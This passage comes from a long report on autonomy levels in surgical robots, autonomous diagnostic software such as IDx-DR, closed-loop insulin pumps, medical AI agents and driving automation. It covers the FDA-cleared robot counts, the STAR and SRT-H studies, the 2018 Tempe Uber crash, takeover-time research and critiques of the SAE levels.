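Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, addressed this by adding two scales, an idea they took from the ALFUS framework for uncrewed systems. They rate the environment from 1, a simple training model, to 5, realistic tissue that moves or changes shape as it would in a living body. They rate the task from 1, such as moving pegs on a training board, to 5, such as stopping sudden bleeding. STAR's work in live pigs would score 5 for environment and 4 for task, while cutting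 rigid bone would score only 3 for environment. These scales are easier to apply than the ALFUS ones because surgery takes place in fewer kinds of environment than the missions ALFUS covers.

### Counting the robots on the market

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a version of the levels to classify the robots that American surgeons could buy. They downloaded every FDA decision since January 2015 from the 510(k) database and from De Novo, the process for new kinds of device with nothing similar on the market. They also searched a registry of medical devices for words related to robots and surgery. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. The team then reviewed 6,445 full reports and grouped 1,620 of them into 49 different robots, with these results:

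| Level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2. Task autonomy | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | – |

The Level 3 robots do quite narrow tasks. The TSolution One, from the same company as ROBODOC, plans and mills bone for knee and hip implants. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 proposes prostate biopsy sites and positions the needle guide. The ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. At Level 2, the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon maps the area to treat.

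Lee and colleagues concluded that surgical robots were becoming more autonomous, but their data support this only weakly. The FDA first cleared two of the three Level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015, and it cleared no new robot at that level in the next eight years. The Level 2 clearance dates are some evidence of a trend, since three of the four robots were first cleared in 2017 or later.

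The 86 percent is also a share of robot models, not of operations. Surgeons control every movement of the da Vinci and use that one model for millions of procedures a year, so the share of robotic operations with this level of control is probably higher.

The seven robots above Level 1 fit the FDA's terminology poorly. Since 2015 the agency has preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots", reasoning that all of them need a surgeon's direct and continuous control. But a surgeon who watches the TSolution One mill a bone is not continuously controlling it in any ordinary sense.

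Lee and colleagues also worried about "predicate creep". Under 510(k), a manufacturer compares a new device with an existing one, and the next manufacturer can then compare its own device with the newer one. Small changes can therefore add up to a much more complex machine that no one has reviewed as something new. Lee and colleagues suggested that levels could help the FDA decide when two robots are no longer equivalent. This seems a sensible use for levels, provided that reviewers agree on a robot's level.

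### One robot, several levels

In practice, experts often disagree about levels, even for well-known robots:

| Classification | Remote-controlled robots such as the da Vinci | Robots that cut bone by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | – |
| Yip and Das | Direct control, the lowest of four steps | Supervised autonomy, the third of four steps |
| Haidegger's scale | 1 | 2 |
| Attanasio and colleagues | 0 | – |
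| Lee and colleagues | 1 | 3 |
| Gumbs and colleagues | 1 | 4 |

The disagreement about the da Vinci's level is mostly about where to start counting. Lee and colleagues begin at Level 1, and Haidegger reserves Level 0 for surgery without a robot. Everyone agrees that the surgeon controls the robot's movements, but the different numbering makes statistics hard to compare. Lee's Level 1 includes both purely remote-controlled robots and those that guide the surgeon's hand, which Yang and colleagues would put at separate levels. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 86 percent figure how many robots have no autonomy in Yang's sense.

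The range for bone-cutting robots, from Level 2 to Level 4, reflects a real disagreement. Gumbs and colleagues put them at Level 4 because the machine cuts the bone after the surgeon has approved the plan. They give the same level to lasers that correct eyesight. After the surgeon sets the parameters and attaches the laser to the eye, the machine follows a program to cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue underneath.

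On Yang's scale, a Level 4 robot makes medical decisions. The surgeon decides beforehand how much tissue the eye laser should remove, so the laser makes no medical decisions and would fit better at Level 2. Level 4 is a reasonable choice for the laser on Haidegger's scale, because the laser completes its part of the treatment from an approved plan while the surgeon mainly watches. Level 4 on that scale is less reasonable for bone-cutting robots, because the surgeon still has to expose the bone and fit the implant.

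Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines, which behave predictably and can make only small adjustments, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan when conditions change a lot. By this definition, the eye laser is highly automatic but hardly autonomous. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the laser follows a program and has not learned its behavior, but they rate it by who removes the tissue. Their rating accurately reflects what the surgeon does by hand, but it is a poor measure of what the machine could cope with.

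Experts also disagree about the market as a whole. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices had already reached Level 3, but about four years later Attanasio and colleagues wrote that commercial surgical robots were still at Level 0. Yet they discuss the Mako under Level 1, because the robot guides the surgeon, and call the AquaBeam's task a problem that industry has solved. These examples suggest that Level 0 was too low for at least some products.

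A single level can also be too coarse to describe one operation. Pore, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-Assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures*, studied robots that steer flexible instruments through blood vessels, airways and the bowel. Reaching the target can take up much of the procedure, and a robot might do this part alone while a doctor does the treatment. Pore and colleagues found the general levels hard to apply to such cases, so they defined levels just for navigation, based on who locates the target, plans the path and moves the instrument.

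### Sewing bowel

Most experiments with more autonomous surgery have involved soft tissue, and the STAR studies are among the best known. In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), the robot sewed pig bowel, both in tissue removed from the animal and in living pigs. In the living pigs, surgeons held the bowel steady outside the body. A camera tracked markers on the tissue, the robot calculated where to place the stitches, and a person supervised each step. Yang and colleagues used this study as their example of Level 2.

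The Children's National announcement *Supervised autonomous robotic surgery is feasible and outperforms standard surgery techniques* lists five measures: how evenly the stitches were spaced, the pressure at which the bowel leaked, how often the needle had to be removed from the tissue, the time taken, and how much the bowel had narrowed. The team reported that STAR did better overall than experienced surgeons working by hand or with a remote-controlled robot. But only 57.8 percent of the stitches needed no adjustment by a person, as Saeidi and colleagues later noted, so the finding applies to a robot and a person working together.

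In the 2022 study, the bowel stayed inside the body and moved with the animal's breathing. The robot now offered a choice of plans, and for this reason the review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* puts STAR at Level 3. The results for the four pigs, and for a fifth in which a surgeon sewed the bowel with hand-held instruments, were as follows:

| Pig | Stitches | Corrections | Minutes | Leak pressure (psi) |
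|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 60 | 0.23 |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 56 | 0.12 |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 66 | 1.2 or more |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 67 | 1.2 or more |
| Surgeon | 21 | 9 | 26 | 1.2 or more |

The team pressure-tested the bowel a week after surgery, stopping at 1.2 psi to preserve the tissue. Healing and inflammation looked similar in all five animals. STAR placed 66 percent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, compared with 57 percent for the surgeon, but the surgeon finished in less than half the time.

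Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making a join that does not leak. This seems too optimistic, since the table shows that two of STAR's four joins leaked at less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's withstood. The comparison group had only one pig, so it is impossible to tell whether this was bad luck or a weakness of the robot. The team could not compare STAR with a da Vinci in live pigs, because the hospital reserved its da Vinci for human patients.

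Corners were particularly difficult, accounting for 12 of the 20 corrections on artificial bowel and 14 of the 29 in live pigs. A robot that had to handle a missed stitch alone would therefore need to do well at corners, where STAR most often needed correction.

### Removing gallbladders

Unlike STAR, the system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not need a person to choose a plan. It has two parts, both trained on recordings of people operating. A planner uses the camera images to generate short instructions in ordinary language, either for the next step or for correcting a bad movement. A second program turns each instruction into movements of a da Vinci's arms.

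The team trained it on gallbladder removals from pig cadavers, according to Periop Leader (2025), a trade publication. The robot had to identify a duct and an artery, clip them and cut between the clips. It completed this phase on all eight test gallbladders, none of which were in its training data, but it worked more slowly than a human surgeon.

Kim and colleagues report that nobody intervened, but *Doctors at Stanford Johns Hopkins and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* mentions "only routine help from humans" in describing the system. Both statements can be true if people helped with preparations but did not steer the robot or correct its errors.

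Eight successes in eight operations are impressive but do not prove that the robot is reliable. A robot that failed in 31 percent of operations would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The gallbladders were also outside the body, where they could not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

Kim and colleagues describe their robot as having step-level autonomy, which does not fit neatly into Yang's levels. The robot goes beyond Level 3 because it needs no approval for its plan. But people had already decided to remove the gallbladder and how to do it, so it is debatable whether the robot makes medical decisions, as Level 4 requires. If the robot shared the monitoring with people and did everything else itself, its degree of autonomy by the earlier formula would be 0.875, compared with 0.625 for STAR on artificial bowel.

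STAR, however, has worked in living animals. In August 2026, the review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still described it as the most advanced example of autonomous surgery before human trials. This judgment is fair if realistic conditions matter most, but SRT-H does more of the work on its own.

*Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) describes a robot that judges depth from the two images of an ordinary surgical camera, without extra cameras on its wrists. Standard 3D reconstruction software could not reproduce the instrument or the organ's surface from images taken inside a living body, so the team retrained it on artificial surgical scenes. The team reported that its method performed as well as or better than earlier ones on several surgical tasks.

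In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot holds the loose thread out of the way while a surgeon sews, which is usually a human assistant's job. The team trained a robot made from inexpensive parts on a modest number of demonstrations, then tested it with a surgeon. Because the surgeon sews and makes the medical decisions, the robot's mistakes should be easier to correct. The STAR robot, by contrast, did the sewing while a human assistant cleared the thread.

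### Surgery over long distances

Remote-controlled surgery began as an idea for treating astronauts, with the surgeon on Earth. In ordinary hospitals, the surgeon's console is in the same room as the patient. According to Nagy and Haidegger, this makes the signal delay too short to notice, and the surgeon still benefits from a comfortable seat and from instruments that are steadier and scale down hand movements.

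Surgeons have also operated from much farther away. In 2001 a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient more than 6,000 kilometers away in Strasbourg, France. The delay was about 155 milliseconds, and the patient recovered. But Nagy and Haidegger wrote in 2020 that long-distance surgery had not become routine, mainly because of delays. In June 2025 a surgeon in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola, about 11,000 kilometers away.

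Part of the delay is unavoidable. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a command from Orlando to Angola and the returning picture together take at least 110 milliseconds. Cameras, computers and network equipment add further delay.

In the STAR experiments, the team imitated breathing by moving the artificial bowel with an amplitude of 3 millimeters, 14 times a minute. If the motion is smooth, the bowel travels at most about 0.7 millimeters during a delay of 155 milliseconds, which a careful surgeon could probably allow for. During a delay of half a second, it could move more than 2 millimeters, enough to put a stitch in the wrong place.

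Attanasio and colleagues argue that remote surgery needs some autonomy to make up for delays and interruptions, much as Ferrell and Sheridan had argued for machines in space. They also note that surgeons could have used robots for remote surgery to keep a safe distance from patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The CorPath GRX, a robot for treating blocked blood vessels, already combines remote control with partial autonomy. The doctor uses a joystick at a separate workstation, which reduces their exposure to X-rays. Lee and colleagues put the robot at Level 2 because it can also perform a set of automated movements that help steer the instruments.

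Distance does not change a robot's level, but if the robot stops working, a surgeon in the same room can walk to the table and continue by hand, while a distant surgeon has to rely on a team at the patient's side. Haidegger's scale does not require a robot to be able to finish without a human response until Level 4, so a long-distance operation with today's remote-controlled robots needs a surgeon with the patient who can take over.

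## Levels for diagnostic software and closed-loop devices, 2018 to 2026

A scale of autonomy for diagnostic software begins with advice rather than remote control, because the software has no robotic arms for a surgeon to steer. At the lowest level, the software points something out and a doctor decides what it means. At the highest, it makes a diagnosis or changes a treatment by itself. The FDA authorized a product that diagnoses without a doctor in 2018, almost four years before the American Medical Association (AMA) had a class for such products.

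### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, causing diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, made by the company IDx, allows the examination to be done in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs the retinas, then one program checks whether the pictures are good enough and another checks them for signs of disease, such as small hemorrhages. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the doctor receives a result saying either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months.

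The FDA announced its decision on IDx-DR on April 11, 2018, three months after the filing date in its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018), and put the software in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Yang and colleagues had expected that more autonomy might mean a slower and stricter review for surgical robots, but that did not happen with IDx-DR. One likely reason is that a specialist examines every referred patient before any treatment, whereas nobody can check a robot's cut before it is made.

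Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The existing staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the same eyes, and an expert reading center graded them without the software. The 819 people with usable results from both divided as follows:

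| | Experts found disease | Experts found no or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software: refer | 173 | 65 |
| Software: test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detected) was 87.2 percent, against a target of 85. Specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software cleared) was 90.7 percent, against a target of 82.5. The margin of error put sensitivity between 81.8 and 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the target. The software detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. About 27 percent of its referrals were unnecessary, which takes up patients' time but does not endanger their sight.

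An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a harder comparison with experts who had better images covering more than twice as much of the retina.

The software gave no result for another 33 people because their pictures were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. This is equivalent to a car leaving its operational design domain, and a person has to arrange another examination. The domain is also narrow, since the FDA authorized IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or older with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software does not screen for other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result.

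Other companies followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a rival product, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, define autonomous medical AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. This definition includes a legal condition, whereas SAE International calls its driving levels technical rather than legal. A manufacturer that refused liability could not call its product autonomous, even if the product worked without human oversight.

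IDx, the company Michael Abràmoff founded, accepted liability in its contracts. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The AMA's policy, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), is that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance.

A good argument for holding the maker of autonomous software liable is that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph has no way to catch the software's mistake. A radiologist can check assistive software's suggestion against the scan, and so remains liable. The doctor still has to use an autonomous product properly, as *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* explains, so a clinic that used one on patients it was not authorized for could not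 expect the maker to pay.

*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) discusses eight situations set out by legal scholars. The scholars thought a doctor might be liable in two of them: ignoring correct advice that matches standard care, and following wrong advice that departs from it. Simulated jurors often excused the doctor who followed the wrong advice. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, conclude that following well-tested software should lower a doctor's risk, but they expect only court decisions to make the law clear. They note that makers may negotiate a cap on what they pay, which would weaken their promise to accept liability.

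### The American Medical Association's classes

The AMA publishes the CPT codes that American doctors and insurers use for billing. The codes normally describe a doctor's work, so they needed new wording for services in which software does some of it. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the three classes for these services that took effect in January 2022. Abràmoff was in the group that wrote them. The billing code for the retinal test originally used the word "automated", but the AMA's panel changed it to "autonomous". Frank and colleagues thought "automated" suggested a more efficient workflow, perhaps with no clinical judgment. SAE International had chosen "automated" over "autonomous" for cars.

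The panel revised the classes in May 2026. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, it had by then accepted 43 codes that used them, and applicants were struggling to tell assistive software from augmentative software. The table combines the definitions in the current *CPT Appendix S* with examples from AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025).

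| Class | What the software produces | What the doctor does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a new measure or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report | Software that checks a heart tracing for signs of weak pumping |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as an index, that goes beyond adding or averaging | Uses the measure in a decision | Estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan |
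| Autonomous | A measure and a conclusion drawn from it | Depends on the level | Retinal test such as IDx-DR |

The autonomous class has three levels:

- **Level I:** The software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor accepts or rejects it. IDx-DR belongs here because somebody still has to make the referral.
- **Level II:** The software is about to act but leaves a reasonable opportunity to stop it. A wearable defibrillator is a rough example, since it sounds an alarm before a shock and a conscious wearer can press buttons to prevent it.
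- **Level III:** The software starts a treatment and continues unless a doctor intervenes. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose comes closest.

The levels given for the defibrillator and the pump are based on the definitions and are not official classifications. The three levels closely resemble the approval, veto and report steps in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale.

The line between assistive and augmentative software is still unclear. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), a pair of reviews written by AI models, points out that assistive software may report a "risk for" a disease and augmentative software a "risk score", so a program that calculates an 8 percent risk of heart failure could be either. One of the reviews also argues that closed-loop insulin fits none of the classes because the system acts on a calculated dose without an interpretation.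 This argument is less convincing, because deciding that a patient needs more insulin is a conclusion, and Level III covers software that acts on its conclusions.

### Insulin, step by step

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). An insulin pump delivers a small background dose all day, and the patient adds larger doses for meals. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and too little can become dangerous within hours.

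The simplest software only gives advice. AAPC's *CPT® 0740T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System* describes a billing code for setting up an algorithm that recommends insulin doses and teaching the patient to use it. A closed-loop system skips the recommendation and changes the dose itself, using a glucose sensor under the skin. Manufacturers reached this in steps:

| Step and example | What the system does | What the patient still does | If sensor readings stop |
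|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at a low (MiniMed 530G, 2013) | Pauses insulin when glucose falls to a set limit | Sets the background dose, counts carbohydrates, doses for meals and corrects highs | The pump cannot pause by itself and continues the background dose |
| Predicts a low (Basal-IQ, 2018) | Pauses insulin before glucose gets that far | The same | The same |
| Hybrid closed loop (MiniMed 670G, 2016) | Raises and lowers the background dose every few minutes | Counts carbohydrates, doses for meals and confirms corrections | The pump soon returns to a preset dose |
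| Automatic corrections (Control-IQ, 2019) | Also gives extra insulin for highs | Counts carbohydrates and doses for meals | The same |
| Simple meal announcements (iLet, 2023) | Also calculates the meal dose | Reports whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller | The patient enters fingerstick readings for a limited time |
| Full closed loop (research systems) | Doses for meals it has not been told about | Changes sensors and pump supplies, treats lows and answers alarms | The pump returns to a preset dose, and the patient has to dose for meals again |

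Manufacturers first automated withholding insulin, which is safer than delivering it. Pausing insulin unnecessarily for an hour or two usually does little harm, but an unnecessary dose can be an emergency. The surgical scales don't reflect this difference in risk because they are based on how much of the task the robot does, not on whether a patient could survive its mistakes.

Automatic dosing for meals came last because food can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to have its full effect. A system that detects a meal only from rising glucose starts late, and if it then gives a large dose, the insulin may still be working after the food has been absorbed. If the user announces the meal, the system can start dosing earlier.

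A missing sensor signal is easier to handle than a false reading because the pump can detect that the signal is missing. Sleeping on a sensor can make glucose look low, and the pump may then stop insulin that the patient needs. A falsely high reading could lead to an overdose. The pump's tube can also become blocked, and the computer then keeps signaling for insulin that doesn't reach the patient.

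Closed-loop insulin devices have no fallback as safe as parking a car on the shoulder. A patient needs insulin all the time, so the pump can safely stop only for a while, and the preset dose is a compromise that may not suit the patient that night. The person responsible for taking over may also be asleep, so a system that doses all night without help still needs an alarm loud enough to wake someone.

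In September 2023 the FDA issued final guidance titled *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, which gives manufacturers engineering advice but does not define levels of autonomy. The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan a fallback mode for failures such as a lost sensor signal, and consider whether users will stop paying attention or lose the skill to take over. Endsley and Kiris studied these out-of-the-loop problems in the 1990s. For an insulin pump, the skill at risk is counting carbohydrates, which a patient may suddenly need after a year without practice.

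### Scales for medical AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. A medical agent might read a scan, look up the patient's earlier results and draft a report. In July 2026, Zhu, Tian and colleagues proposed three levels for such agents in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. At Level 1, the agent answers requests and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, it breaks up the task and chooses its own tools, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. At Level 3, it handles the whole job, from checking the image to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a person only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues judged that no system had fully reached Level 3.

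Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, end their scale earlier, at an agent that works under supervision. In their MRI example, a Level 0 program explains what an MRI is, a Level 2 program judges whether a particular patient should have one, and a Level 3 program drafts the order for a doctor to sign. Level 1 programs extract and organize information, such as a medication list. They use the levels to decide what to test, since a good examination score is little evidence that a program can safely place an order.

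The scales have different ancestors:

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | Drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Agent suggests, clinician decides | Agent does the whole job and reports exceptions | Driving, surgical robots and general AI agents |
| Ye and colleagues | Program gives general information | Agent acts under supervision | Scales for clinical decisions and AI agents |
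| *BehaviorSFT* | No automation | AI does everything within its defined scope | Driving |
| Shujaat | Dentist uses ordinary tools | AI works alone in a very limited setting | Driving, medical and surgical robots, and the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues |

*BehaviorSFT* (2025) stays closest to the car scale, replacing the dynamic driving task with a "dynamic clinical task". But a human still monitors the AI at Level 3 of its scale, whereas the user of a Level 3 car can stop watching. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, Shujaat (2026) departs further from the car scale by turning the operational design domain into a "clinical operating domain", which includes the type of patient and how long a mistake remains reversible. This is an improvement for medicine, because a dentist can replace a badly planned aligner but cannot put back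 removed bone. Shujaat acknowledges that nobody has tested the scale in practice.

The title "consultant" also means different things on different scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sets out the general scale that Ye and colleagues cite, defines its levels by the user's role, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026), the consultant at Level 2 is the AI. A hospital that asked for an agent "at consultant level" could therefore get a program that advises its doctors or one that mostly works alone and asks them for advice. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without input, and who has authority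 over it.

Some agents already do more than advise. In a pilot project in Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic may renew prescriptions independently, according to the resolution that reprints the AMA's liability policy. The resolution calls for the AMA to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing. The AMA announced that its delegates, at their 2026 annual meeting, adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Shortly before, the AMA's billing panel had refined its definitions of three levels of autonomous software.

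## The driving levels in use, 2018 to 2026

SAE International assigns a prototype the level of automation its maker intends for the finished product, even while a safety driver watches the road. A fatal crash in 2018 showed that a car's level can be a poor guide to who is keeping it safe. Since then, carmakers have sold Level 3 features and mostly withdrawn them, while driverless taxis have spread to more than two dozen cities.

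### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an Uber operator sat in the driver's seat. The US agency that investigates transportation accidents reconstructed the last few seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

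| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down toward her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
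| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held off braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Steered left |

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

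By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in such cases the software waited one second without alerting the operator, and Uber relied on the operator to notice the danger and act. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that an ordinary car of the same model might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

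The NTSB described Uber's system as intended to be Level 4, but Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her job was at least as demanding as a Level 2 driver's. She was the main safeguard in an emergency, and in that one respect the car protected people less than a standard production Volvo.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The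 operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The operator's behavior was reckless, but Uber had good reason to expect some inattention. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the video of them. After the crash, Uber put the second operator back, monitored operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the one-second delay. These changes made testing safer without changing the car's intended level.

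### Taking back control

At Level 3, people don't have to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, but they do have to start driving after doing something else. Researchers have therefore measured how long people take to take over and how well they drive afterward.

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave people in a driving simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle in their lane. The drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse. A short reaction time can therefore be a bad sign, because the driver may have acted without first finding out what was happening.

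Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-emergency requests for the driver to take over. Their 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in a simulator. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest drivers matter more than the median because a carmaker has to plan for everyone who buys the car.

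Drivers also need time to regain steady control after putting their hands on the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A study that measures only the time until the first touch of the wheel or brake would miss most of this. A meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that people took over faster in urgent situations and when they had done it before, and more slowly when they were holding a device.

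Most of these experiments used simulators and participants who knew that something was likely to happen. An owner who has used a feature for a year without a difficult request may well be slower to respond.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 motorway features, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 60 kilometers per hour, a car travels about 167 meters in that time. At 130, to which regulators have since raised the speed limit in the rule, it travels about 361 meters. Ten seconds was enough for most, but not all, of the drivers in these experiments to take the wheel. They needed much longer to steer steadily.

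### Critics of the levels and their answers

Thomas Sheridan, who had helped write the ten levels of 1978, was among the critics of Level 3. Level 3 makes the driver responsible for the fallback when the driver is least prepared for it. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019), Inagaki and Sheridan argued that a driver may be unable to respond properly in the time available, through no fault of their own. They examined ways to improve the definition, including giving the system authority to act when the driver does not.

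SAE's standard permits this but does not require it, and carmakers did more than the minimum. According to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, Mercedes gave its Level 3 system backup steering, brakes and power, and a car must stop safely if its driver ignores a request to take over. Inagaki and Sheridan were therefore right about the definition, but their criticism applies less to the cars people could buy.

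Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argued in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* that a numbered list of levels suggests steady progress toward a car that can drive anywhere, and draws attention away from what the technology depends on, such as suitable roads and people who work out of sight. For example, the software in Uber's test car would start only on routes that Uber had already mapped in detail by driving them manually, and the label "Level 4" gives no indication of that work.

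In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that the SAE levels assume more automation must mean less human control, and proposed rating the two separately. A modern camera, for instance, is highly automated, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. This distinction is useful for design, but it is weaker as a criticism of the SAE levels, which cover only the driving task and leave the destination and route to the passenger.

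The standard's defenders can point out that it rejects many of the ideas its critics attack, such as that the levels are ranks or measure safety. Eley and colleagues describe it as a "learning device" that developed along with the field, though they acknowledge that hybrid visions of driving automation have been hard to fit into it.

This is a reasonable defense of the document but a weaker one of the level numbers, because most people who hear "Level 4" will never read the explanations that come with it. The NTSB also thought that the levels were hard for the general public to relate to and that product names such as Autopilot added to the confusion.

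Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of self-driving cars, has proposed grouping vehicles by what the human is responsible for. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen, a law professor, and Koopman use four modes:

| Mode | What the person does | Who answers for the driving | Nearest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Drives, perhaps with some help | The driver | 0 and 1 |
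| Supervisory | Watches while the car steers and controls its speed | The driver, if the car gives a fair chance to step in | 2 |
| Autonomous | Need not watch | The manufacturer | 3 to 5 |
| Testing | Supervises an unfinished system, as a trained operator | The manufacturer | Any |

The testing mode is the most obvious improvement. It would have classed Uber's car separately from a finished driverless taxi and made clear that somebody had to supervise the car.

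The scheme gives less detail than SAE's about the autonomous group. A Level 3 driver can watch a film but cannot sleep, while a Level 4 passenger can do either, so a buyer would still need to know the car's level. Responsibility also has to pass to the Level 3 driver at some point after a takeover request, and a court would have to decide when the driver had a fair chance to respond. But the modes show more directly than a number who will be at fault.

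### Level 3 cars, sold and withdrawn

Honda leased 100 Level 3 sedans in Japan in 2021. Mercedes and BMW then sold Level 3 features on their most expensive cars, and by the end of 2026 both had retreated. BMW offered its version, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 to the middle of 2026 and left it out of the updated 7 Series. Figures from Auto.cz show what the buyer got, compared with BMW's Level 2 system:

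| | Personal Pilot L3 (Level 3) | Motorway Assistant (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Where it works | Slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway | Suitable roads with separated directions of travel |
| Hands | Off the wheel | Off the wheel |
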